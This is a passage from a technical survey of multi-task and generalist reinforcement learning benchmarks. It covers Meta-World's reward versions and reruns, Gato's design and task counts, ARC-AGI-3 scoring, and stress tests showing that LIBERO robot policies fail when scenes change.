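All tasks share the φs, and each has its own short list of ws. As an additional safeguard, PaCo leaves a task out of the update and resets its ws if that task's training loss passes a threshold (*Efficient Multi-Task and Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Parameter-Compositional Framework*, 2023).

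MOORE, from *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (2023), trains four expert networks for MT10 and six for MT50. It keeps their outputs at right angles to each other so that the experts do not all learn the same thing, then combines the outputs according to the task.

### How the rewards changed

The first reward functions, now called V1, were all adapted from one for picking up an object and placing it at a goal. Rewards for the other tasks left out some of its steps. The pick-and-place reward guided the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, close the gripper, lift, carry, lower. On some tasks, an agent could optimise its V1 reward without succeeding reliably.

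V2 replaced these with 50 mostly separate functions. Each function scores several conditions from 0 to 1, such as whether the gripper holds the object, then combines the scores and multiplies the result by 10. On the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward per step starts slightly below zero and peaks near 1,200, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10.

Differences in reward scale matter because the tasks share a value function. Under V1, the reward for pick-and-place peaks at 1,200 per step, while a hypothetical second task might peak at 10. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earned the maximum reward at every step forever would have a value of 1,200 / (1 − 0.99) = 120,000 on the first task and 1,000 on the second. If the network's estimates are both wrong by 1%, the errors are 1,200 and 10. Training reduces the squared errors, which are 1,440,000 and 100, so the first task contributes 14,400 times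 as much to the loss. Training can therefore keep improving the estimates for pick-and-place while doing little to improve those for the other task.

McLean and colleagues trained the multi-head agent on both versions and found a much lower value-function loss and a higher success rate under V2. The lower loss alone is weak evidence, because dividing every reward by 120 would divide the squared error by 14,400 without reducing the network's relative error. The higher success rate is better evidence that V2 makes learning easier.

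V2's designers wanted differences in reward scale to be a smaller part of the challenge. They adjusted the reward functions until PPO, trained on one task at a time for 20 million steps, succeeded about 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. A good V2 score is therefore evidence that a method can learn many tasks whose rewards someone has already put on a common scale. Rewards for tasks from different sources would not usually share a scale.

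### The reruns

The new rewards overwrote the old ones in the software, and later papers copied scores from earlier ones without accounting for the change. The published score for Soft Modularization came from V1, and those for PaCo and MOORE came from V2. McLean and colleagues reimplemented all three methods and trained each ten times on both versions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

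| Method | MT10, published | MT10, V1 rerun | MT10, V2 rerun | MT50, published | MT50, V1 rerun | MT50, V2 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |

In the published MT10 scores, the oldest method ranks last and the newest first, which suggests steady progress. Under the V2 reward, Soft Modularization moves from last to first, although it leads MOORE by only 1.7 points and the two are better treated as tied. Soft Modularization's V1 rerun almost exactly matches its published score, so the change of reward is a good explanation for its 13-point gain.

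PaCo dropped for a different reason. The reruns left out its safeguard against exploding losses, and the original paper reports 71.6 without it, close to the rerun's 73.6. The new ranking therefore shows that the published comparison underrated Soft Modularization, but not that the full PaCo method is worse.

The MT50 ranking is less certain because another table in *Meta-World+* gives 72.0 for the V2 rerun of MOORE, instead of 65.3. With the higher figure, MOORE would keep most of its published lead.

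The V1 reruns are also hard to interpret. McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its own paper, so PaCo and MOORE ran on V1 with settings chosen for V2. Even so, a fall from 73.6 to 26.2 suggests that PaCo without its safeguard depends heavily on well-scaled rewards.

The reward version does not explain every discrepancy. *PaCo* (2022) reports 63.0 for Soft Modularization on MT10, while McLean and colleagues got 84.9, apparently with the same V2 rewards. PCGrad's published scores were 90 on MT10 and 70 on MT50, but the V1 reruns reached only 70.5 and 45.8. McLean and colleagues suspect that the published scores came from an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

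Other details also vary under the same names:

- The official documentation says that object and goal positions are fixed in MT10 and MT50, whereas recent papers vary them.
- The documentation's MT10 includes opening a box, but the current software has closing a window instead.
- McLean and colleagues say that multi-task agents see the goal's position and meta-learning agents do not. *To Retain or to Adapt* hides it on MT10, and *METTA* (2026) shows it on ML10 and ML45.

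The last difference could matter a great deal, because an agent that cannot see the goal has to find it by trial and error.

The new release lets users choose either reward version. McLean and colleagues also urge researchers to run competing methods themselves instead of copying published numbers. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) still compares its score with the official results of methods that receive exact positions. It reports 74.5% on the 50 tasks from camera images, after only 300,000 steps per task. This is impressive because learning from images is harder, but the size of its advantage depends on how the official results were produced.

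### Larger plain networks

The specialized architectures often had more parameters as well as new ideas. In *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the Soft Modularization network had 485,766 parameters on MT10, while CARE, a mixture-of-experts method, had 1,871,534. If CARE scores higher in such a comparison, its size may be the reason.

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) tested this by widening the plain multi-head network until it had about as many parameters as each specialized architecture. The network had three hidden layers and trained for two million steps per task. At that size, it matched or beat Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE on both MT10 and MT50. Widening it more improved results further, with diminishing returns, but adding a fourth layer did not help.

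Most of the benefit came from the critic, the part that estimates values. They shrank the layers of either the critic or the actor, which chooses the actions, from 1,024 units to 400 or 200. Shrinking the actor made little difference, but shrinking the critic made performance much worse. This makes sense if the difficulty is fitting the values of many tasks at once, and it agrees with the trouble that V1's unequal rewards caused. In offline learning, by contrast, Cetin and colleagues found that enlarging the policy helped most. Both results may be right, because their policies had to learn from a fixed mixture of data.

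To isolate the architectures, McLean and colleagues removed PaCo's safeguard and Soft Modularization's task-weighting scheme, both part of the published methods, so their experiment is not enough to show that size explains recent progress. They also cite a 2022 study by Kurin and colleagues, which found that gradient projection did not significantly beat a well-regularised baseline. Given both results, any new multi-task method should at least be compared with a plain network of equal size.

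Researchers treat dormant neurons, units that have almost stopped responding, as a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. McLean and colleagues found that wider networks had more dormant neurons on MT10, but that even the widest had almost none on MT50. They conclude that a greater variety of tasks keeps large networks adaptable. They did not test whether the MT50 networks would learn a new task faster, and the widest networks had higher success rates on MT10 despite their dormant neurons.

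They also acknowledge that Meta-World is an easy setting in several ways. Its tasks are short, give frequent rewards, and resemble one another much more than Atari games do.

### Results on held-out tasks

The first tests on ML10 and ML45 compared three methods. MAML learns initial weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. RL² uses a network whose memory lasts from one practice episode to the next. PEARL infers a compact description of the task from the agent's experience. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Yu and colleagues reported.

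| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 25 | 36 | 21 | 24 |
| RL² | 50 | 10 | 43 | 20 |
| PEARL | 43 | 0 | 11 | 30 |

MAML did better on ML10's held-out tasks than on its training tasks, a generalisation gap of −11 points. The five held-out tasks may have been easier for it. The designers picked these tasks individually, unlike Procgen's generated levels, and each accounts for 20 points of the score. They also chose training tasks that resemble the held-out ones in structure, so success on ML10 or ML45 is evidence of transfer to related tasks, not arbitrary ones.

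These results depend on the reward version too. When McLean and colleagues reran MAML and RL², they found no statistical difference between MAML under V1, MAML under V2 and RL² under V2. Only RL² under V1 did much worse, scoring about the same as in the original tests. RL² takes the reward as a network input, so unscaled V1 rewards probably disrupted it directly. The original table therefore made RL² look worse at generalising than it was.

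Training on more tasks did not help MAML, whose success on held-out tasks was about the same with 10, 25 or 45 training tasks. Adding training levels did help in Procgen. Forty-five tasks may be too few to show such an effect, and McLean and colleagues call for benchmarks with many more kinds of task.

More recent methods have improved on these results. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) reports the highest overall success rates on both ML10 and ML45 among the methods it compares, all under V2 rewards. Its agent gets no separate practice episodes. During the test, it updates an estimate of how the new task works without changing the network's weights. But on ML10, MAML had a slightly better average rank across the tasks, 2.25 against 2.50. A method can have a higher mean success rate but a worse average rank if it does much better on a few tasks and slightly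 worse on the rest. Suppose one method scores 90 on one task and 10 on four others, while another scores 20 on all five. The first has the higher mean, 26 against 20, but the second ranks first on four of the five tasks.

Offline tests can also include held-out tasks. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2021) train an agent on fixed recordings from several tasks, then give it fewer than five recorded attempts at a new one. The agent has to adapt without practice, so its success also depends on whether those recordings contain useful behaviour.

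### Failed tasks and transfer

A success rate of 66% on MT50 could mean that the arm succeeds in about two-thirds of its attempts at every task, or that it always succeeds at 33 tasks and never at the other 17. Actual results seem closer to the second case. When McLean and colleagues built an intermediate set of 25 tasks, they chose 12 that their agents had solved in MT50 and 13 that the agents had not solved.

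*DaCe-DT* (2026), an offline multi-task method, shows why results for individual tasks are useful. Besides Meta-World, it reports scores on eight mazes, where it averages 36.9, compared with 18.2 for an earlier method, Prompt-DT. But two mazes account for more than two-thirds of DaCe-DT's total. It scores 0 on two others, and it does worse than Prompt-DT on two of the eight, scoring 4.5 to Prompt-DT's 41.1 on one of them.

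The same paper reports 88.4% on MT50, from a single training run on near-optimal data. Researchers usually make such datasets by training a separate soft actor-critic agent on each task and recording about a million steps from each. They also use Meta-World recordings to test whether offline agents depend on their rewards and to study learning from preferences. A high multi-task score on the near-optimal data shows that one network can reproduce the skills of 50 single-task agents, but the network can achieve that score even if nothing it learns on one task helps with another.

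To test whether skills transfer, researchers need to compare the shared policy with separate policies that had the same amount of training per task. *PaCo* makes this comparison for MT10. Separate soft actor-critic agents, trained for two million steps each, averaged 61.9%, and a single agent trained on all ten tasks averaged 62.9%, with a spread of 8 points. Sharing one network saved parameters without lowering the average, but there is no sign that the tasks helped each other overall. Some may have gained while others lost. The full PaCo method averaged 85.4%, well above the separate agents, possibly because of transfer, its larger set of weights or its more stable training.

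Comparing MT10 with MT50 does not settle the question either. The multi-head agent's mean success falls as the set grows from 10 to 25 to 50 tasks. McLean and colleagues suspect that the network runs out of capacity, but the added tasks may also be harder. Reporting the MT50 agent's success on the original ten tasks would separate these explanations. If it did better on them than an agent trained on those ten alone, with equal training per task, the other forty must have helped.

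## Gato and later agents trained on hundreds of tasks

Meta-World's tasks all use the same robot arm. Gato, a network that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2022, learned 604 tasks with many different bodies, controls and kinds of input. With one set of weights, it could play Atari games, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption photographs and hold a simple conversation. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) used Gato to test the hypotheses that one network can become capable at many tasks and that it can then learn more tasks from little extra data. Gato's best-known score is relevant only to the first hypothesis.

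### How observations and actions become tokens

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 1.2 billion parameters. It reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, so its designers had to put every kind of data into that form:

- Text becomes whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word or part of a word.
- An image becomes a row of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels.
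- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous values, such as joint angles and torques, go into 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. A compression formula first brings larger values into that range.

Suppose a recorded action sets a torque of 0.5. That is three-quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. When Gato outputs this token during a test, the software turns it back into a torque of about 0.5.

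Each time step consists of the observation's tokens, a separator and the action's tokens. The training loss covers only text and actions:

loss = −(sum of log p(token | earlier tokens), over text and action tokens)

Gato was trained on the control tasks by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to predict recorded actions. Most of the recordings came from reinforcement learning agents that had each specialised in one task. Gato never learned from the rewards, but Reed and colleagues used them to choose the data, keeping episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return.

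The tester specifies the task by giving Gato the opening of a successful demonstration, up to 1,024 tokens long, instead of a task label. Gato then continues from that point.

### More than 450 tasks above half the expert's return

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and normalised its average return. They defined the expert's return as the highest average that the specialist agent sustained over a long run of episodes. Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks. (The total seems to include eight text and image datasets, which have no expert return. The control tasks number 596.)

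A higher threshold would have given a much lower count. On the 45 Meta-World tasks in its training data, Gato passed 50% of the expert's return on 44 tasks, 80% on 35, and 90% on only three.

The specialist agents also differed in quality. In seven of the 51 main Atari games, they played worse than an average person, so Gato could have matched them perfectly in those games and still fallen short of human play. Gato reached the human average in 23 games.

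The number 604 also overstates the variety of the tasks. DM Lab, a set of three-dimensional worlds for testing navigation and vision, supplied 254 of them. Another 110 came from four versions of the DM Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies, so controlling the same body from exact positions and from camera images could count as two tasks. Later work also uses tasks with similar overlaps. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) studies the effect of the number of tasks using 160 tasks from three domains.

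Gato performed worse than networks trained on a single benchmark. A network of the same size as Gato, trained only on the 51 Atari games, beat the average person in 44 of them. Another, about a fifteenth of Gato's size and trained only on Meta-World, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts across all 50 tasks. These results do not prove that Gato's tasks interfered with one another, because Atari games made up only about a fifth of its training data, compared with all of the Atari specialist's.

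### Fine-tuning on held-out tasks

To test the second hypothesis, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data. Ideally, Gato would have learned each one from demonstrations in its prompt, but the prompt was too short to hold them. The block-stacking robot, for example, has two cameras that each produce 128-by-128-pixel images. At full size, each image would take 64 tokens, so 1,024 tokens would hold fewer than eight time steps, or under 0.4 seconds of a 20-second episode.

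Reed and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task. They used a smaller version of Gato and compared four starting points: a model pretrained on all the data, one pretrained on data from the new task's domain, one pretrained on only text and images, and one with no pretraining.

| Held-out task | Effect of pretraining | Benefit of adding other domains |
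|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | helped | clear |
| Meta-World assembly | helped, except with text and images alone, which did harm | small but consistent |
| Collecting apples in DM Lab | helped | none visible, since DM Lab data alone nearly gave the maximum score |
| Atari Boxing | did not help | none |

In Boxing, the network with random starting weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, even though Gato's training data included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. All four tasks came from domains that Gato had trained on, so even the successes show only that it could adapt to new tasks within those domains.

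Gato did better on a real robot. Without fine-tuning, it stacked blocks of unseen shapes about as well as a network trained only on stacking. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on the first group of shapes, compared with 23% for the stacking-only network, and in 50.5% on the third group, compared with 39.3%.

Reed and colleagues then changed the task from putting a red block on a blue one, which the robot did in all the training data, to putting the blue block on a green one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, which took less than three hours to record, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining probably explains most of this difference, although Gato's fine-tuning data also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task.

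### Atari agents that learn from returns

Gato's designers thought offline reinforcement learning might close the gap to the experts. Two other projects from 2022 trained Atari agents that used rewards.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) extends the Decision Transformer, one of the methods tested on Procgen, to many games at once. During a test, the network generates its own target return and then chooses an action to match it. The researchers reserved five games for fine-tuning: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. For each game, they continued training on about 500,000 recorded transitions, which is 1% of that game's original dataset, or around nine hours of play at the usual 15 decisions per second.

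The experiment fine-tuned a separate network for each new game. It therefore tests the claim that pretraining gives a useful starting point, which is weaker than the claim that one agent can play a game it has never seen.

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) trains a single value-based policy on recordings from 40 Atari games. When much of the recorded play was poor, the policy played substantially better than the recordings, while methods based on supervised learning did badly. With near-optimal recordings, Q-learning still outperformed supervised networks of 200 million parameters, even with half as many parameters.

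These Atari scores come from the games the policy trained on, so they need not contradict the Procgen results, where cloning did better mainly when the data covered many levels. Learning from rewards can improve on poor recordings of a known game without making the policy any better at an unfamiliar one.

### A suite of 200 control tasks

Hansen and colleagues returned to learning by practice in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025). They trained a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, across 200 tasks using demonstrations and language instructions. Their suite, MMBench, covers robot arms, walking, navigation, arcade games and classic control problems from ten domains, including Meta-World.

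MMBench changes some of its many tasks so that they can all share one interface. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MMBench runs every episode for a fixed length and replaces Atari's button presses with continuous actions. In the original hopper task, an episode ends when the hopper falls, so hopper scores from MMBench and D4RL are not directly comparable.

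A score on the 200 training tasks, like Gato's count, measures how much one network can learn to do. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) extends the suite with ten held-out tasks for testing transfer. It also provides 427 hours of recorded video, some of it from people playing, and a language instruction for every task. Because bodies have different numbers of controls, it pads every action to 16 numbers and marks which ones each body uses.

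Agents still usually learn new tasks through further training. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) starts with world models that have learned 70 tasks and trains them on ten more, all at once. It also measures how well they still perform the original 70. This is a stricter test than fine-tuning a separate copy for each Atari game, because an agent that forgets an old skill whenever it learns a new one does not become more general. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent that controls several kinds of robot arm. This agent is also fine-tuned on human demonstrations of each new task before it practises on its own.

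### Games the agent has never seen

Some newer tests evaluate agents without fine-tuning. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds clearly outperformed its predecessor in ASKA and Minecraft, two games it was not trained on. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize organisation launched in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, so the agent has to discover both by playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The scores depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with software that preserves its reasoning, but scored 70.3% with the standard software,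 which carries over only the notes the model chooses to keep. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard software, at 81.2%.

### How the choice of average changes the ranking

With hundreds of tasks, the summary can decide which agent looks best. Here are the normalised scores of three invented agents on five tasks:

| Agent | Scores on the five tasks | Mean | Median | Tasks above 50 |
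|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55, 55, 55, 55, 55 | 55 | 55 | 5 |
| B | 100, 100, 100, 10, 10 | 64 | 100 | 3 |
| C | 300, 45, 45, 45, 45 | 96 | 45 | 1 |

C has the highest mean, B the highest median and A the highest count. Gato's threshold count would rank A first, even though A never scores much above half the expert's level.

The choice of expert can also change the result. Suppose random play earns 0 on the last four tasks, and the researchers had used weaker experts there, with returns of 80 instead of 100. C's scores on those tasks would rise from 45 to 56 (45/80 as a percentage), and its count would rise from one to five, without any change in its behaviour.

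*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) contains an example of this disagreement. It compares one agent trained on 26 Atari games with 26 agents trained on one game each. The shared agent had a higher mean score relative to human play, which the paper takes as evidence that, overall, learning some games improved play on others. But its median score was lower, so the gains may have come from a few games while scores on the typical game fell. The shared agent also used a different architecture, which could account for some of the gain.

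An agent's overall score also depends on whether it is averaged over tasks or over domains. An agent that scored 80 on all 254 of Gato's DM Lab tasks and 20 on the other 342 control tasks would average 46 over tasks. Averaging within each of the 16 domains first, as Reed and colleagues did when they compared network sizes, would give 24, because DM Lab would then count no more than a domain with a single task.

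ARC-AGI-3 uses people as its reference and measures how quickly they learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so people who gave up do not affect it. The formula, which *Schema* (2026) sets out, has three parts:

1. A completed level earns (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.
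2. The game's score is the weighted average over all its levels, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on. Unfinished levels earn 0.
3. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

For example, an agent might play a game with three levels and a human baseline of 20 actions on each. It completes the first level in 20 actions and the second in 40, then gets stuck. It earns 1 and 0.25 for these levels, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6 = 25%. Completing both levels in ten actions would raise this to only 50%, because the two levels carry half the weight. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) averages these scores over all the games. An agent therefore cannot make up for failing one game by playing another extremely well, as C did in the example above.

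### Does breadth show generality?

As part of their case for breadth, Reed and colleagues propose to keep widening the training data until it includes every task, behaviour and body of interest. If that worked, weak performance on unfamiliar tasks would matter less, because few tasks people care about would be unfamiliar. They also expect varied training to make new tasks easier to learn, and the cart-pole and block-stacking results support this.

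The reply is that breadth helps with a new task only if that task shares something with the old ones. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) credits Gato with the most diverse set of decision-making tasks of any policy, but notes that Gato's approach relies on patterns that carry over between tasks. Apparently, too few carried over to Boxing. Chollet's objection that enough training data can produce almost any level of skill also applies to the count of 450 tasks, because a network that had learned hundreds of unrelated routines could reach the same count as one that had learned something common to all the tasks.

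The ARC-AGI-3 results are much stronger evidence of generality than Gato's count, because they measure learning in unfamiliar games. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system that also learns during play, by testing guesses about a game's rules and writing the confirmed ones to files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games. Gato's designers wanted it to learn from its context in a similar way, but that context held only 1,024 tokens.

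These successes do not show that training on more control tasks produces the ability, because the leading models also learned from enormous amounts of text and code. Gato's fine-tuning experiments tried to isolate the effect of breadth, but nobody has published a comparison that does so.

There is also disagreement over which ARC-AGI-3 score to use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done, and attributes GPT-5.6's low official score largely to software that discarded its reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but expects a future general intelligence to manage with the standard software. The higher score better shows what a model can do in normal use, where it would keep its reasoning, while the standard score is more useful for comparing models from different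 companies under the same conditions.

Even a perfect score leaves doubt about how far the ability extends. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can model new environments, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize does not claim that the model is generally intelligent. ARC Prize's games are new to the agent, but they are all turn-based, with fixed rules and a definite goal.

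## LIBERO: high scores that fall when the scene changes

Gato identified its task from the opening of a demonstration, but most newer robot models receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". These are called vision-language-action models, and LIBERO is the benchmark researchers report most often for them. The best scores are close to 100%, but many of the same models fail when someone moves the objects or the camera, or changes the arm's starting pose.

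### The tasks and their original purpose

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The task instructions come from templates based on descriptions of everyday human activity, and people recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm. The reward is 1 when the goal is met, for instance when the bowl is on the plate, and 0 otherwise.

| Suite | Tasks | What differs between the tasks |
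|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | the location of the bowl to pick up, next to an identical one elsewhere |
| Object | 10 | the object to pick up |
| Goal | 10 | the goal, with the same objects in the same layout |
| Long | 10 | a mixture, in longer tasks |
| LIBERO-90 | 90 | a mixture, in short tasks |

LIBERO was meant for lifelong learning, in which an agent learns tasks one after another and loses access to the earlier data. Liu and colleagues measured how much old skills helped with new tasks and how much the agent forgot. They found that the policy did no better with a language model's encoding of the instruction than with an encoding of the task's number.

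Most researchers now skip the sequence and train on all the demonstrations at once. They test on the same 40 tasks, from the first four suites, with 50 attempts at each. This is offline multi-task learning, with the instruction as the task label. Most of the models learn by behavioural cloning, as Gato did.

Reinforcement learning is becoming more common for fine-tuning. RIPT-VLA, for example, starts from OpenVLA-OFT, a cloned model, makes several attempts at a task in the simulator, and reinforces the successful ones. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) uses LIBERO's 0-or-1 rewards to generate new recordings for pretraining. Most entrants still start from the fixed demonstrations, although practice in the simulator is no longer offline learning. The test still measures how well a policy has learned a known set of tasks.

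### A high score without language

The test hardly differs from the training data. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured the starting positions in the Object suite. In six of the ten tasks, the target object starts in the same place in all 50 test attempts. In the other four, its starting position varies by at most 1.9 cm and is always within 5 mm of a starting position in the demonstrations.

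Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, built a 90-million-parameter policy that receives the task's number instead of the written instruction. It succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. OpenVLA, a well-known model with 7 billion parameters, had published scores of 84.7%, 88.4%, 79.2% and 53.7% on the same suites. The smaller policy had some advantage, because Jiang and colleagues trained it separately for each suite and reported the best of several checkpoints. They conclude that a high score is not evidence of broader ability, but not that high-scoring models lack it.

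Small differences between top scores mean little. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. From the published averages, they could prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed records. On one suite, a lead of 99.8% over 99.0% is four more successes in 500 attempts.

When Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states with the same program that produced the 50 official ones, the success rates of three models changed by less than a percentage point. This shows that the models have not simply memorised the official states. The problem is that the program draws from a narrow range.

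### Two stress tests

In October 2025, two groups published altered versions of the benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. The table averages the leaderboard results over the four suites, using the figures reproduced in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). π0 and π0.5 are models from the company Physical Intelligence.

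| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| objects' colour, texture or size | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| objects' positions swapped | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| a different task in the same scene | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The first two changes leave the required movements almost the same, so a model that repeats a recorded motion can still succeed. OpenVLA's 97% with reworded instructions is far above its published average of 76.5% on the unaltered suites, so the leaderboard and the original results evidently come from different set-ups.

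Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 10,030 variants of the 40 tasks for *LIBERO-Plus*. These are some of their first results, by type of change.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
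| object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |

Some of the camera changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. The camera can be up to twice as far away, or up to 75 degrees around from its usual position. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot. Without it, a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 16.8% of attempts under the camera changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

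### Removing or changing the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only slightly when the wording of the instructions changed, which could mean that the model can interpret paraphrases or that it doesn't use the instructions. To test this, Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite but dropped sharply on the Long suite.

They then asked for a different object in the same scene. They changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and the simulator checked for the sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and in the recorded cases the arm usually still went for the original object. Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced an instruction with random letters. When they removed the target object, the arm grasped at the place where the object normally stood.

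The standard score could not have revealed this, because it would not distinguish a policy that reads the instruction and looks for the named object from one that recognises the scene and repeats the motion recorded there.

| Policy | Standard test | Blank instruction | New target in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads the instruction | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| recognises the scene | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

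In the Object suite, each scene has the same instruction in training and testing, so both policies make the same movements and get the same score. CoinRun's levels had the same flaw, because the coin was always next to the wall. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT behaved like the policy that recognises the scene.

These models do use language in some settings. Ide and colleagues tested several models on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, and replaced each task's instruction with another task's. The models completed the newly requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of attempts and never did the original one. This is probably because the suite's demonstrations pair one scene with ten instructions, so a model can't learn the tasks without using the text.

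Even on that suite, choosing among ten familiar instructions takes little understanding. The policy that takes no language input scored 98.8% when it was given one of ten task numbers instead. When Ide and colleagues added two irrelevant words to the correct instruction, the success rate fell by 61.6 percentage points for SmolVLA, a small model, and by 51.2 points for a version of it fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data.

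### Faults in the stress tests

Some of the failures come from flaws in the tests. LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the task changes. In the different-task test, a model may therefore have received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal. A model that followed its instruction perfectly would then score 0. Some models may also never have received the reworded instructions, which would make that test the same as the standard one.

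Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which leaderboard entries this affects. They cite an independent rerun, reported in a software issue thread, in which π0.5 succeeded at 26% of the changed tasks with the correct instruction and 4% with the old one. The low scores for swapped positions remain valid because the instruction is supposed to stay the same in those tests.

Ide and colleagues found a different fault in LIBERO-Plus, where 84.7% of the instructions ended with added settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". A test of a new camera angle was therefore also a test of how a model handled strange text. Removing this text raised the two SmolVLA models' success rates by 18 to 52 points, depending on the suite, but changed the other eight models' rates by at most 8. On the Object variants, π0 had led the fine-tuned SmolVLA by 36.5 points, but it trailed by 12.4 once the text was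 removed.

Fei and colleagues also removed candidate tasks that most models had solved, which might have exaggerated the drops in score. The effect seems small, since OpenVLA-OFT's scores for each type of change differ by at most about five points between the first tests and the final benchmark.

Some other tests are impossible for any policy to pass. LIBERO-PRO includes a set of tasks, outside its leaderboard, that move the target object by up to 35 cm. Singh and Kanjilal found that the largest shift in one direction put the object out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks.

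To make a fairer test, Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA, another vision-language-action model, fell from 97.8% on the standard positions to 22.1% on these, while π0.5 fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%. The two models differed by 67 points on the new positions, but by less than one point on the standard ones.

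π0.5's result also depended on how often it looked. These models predict a series of actions from each observation. With ten actions between observations, π0.5 scored 89.5% at the moved positions, but with its default of 50 it scored 40.2%. Part of what looks like memorised movement may therefore come from the software that runs the model.

Jiang and colleagues object more generally that the altered scenes lie outside the training data, so a drop may reflect weak generalisation rather than overfitting to the benchmark. Either way, the standard score overstates how well the model would do in a slightly different scene.

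### More varied training data

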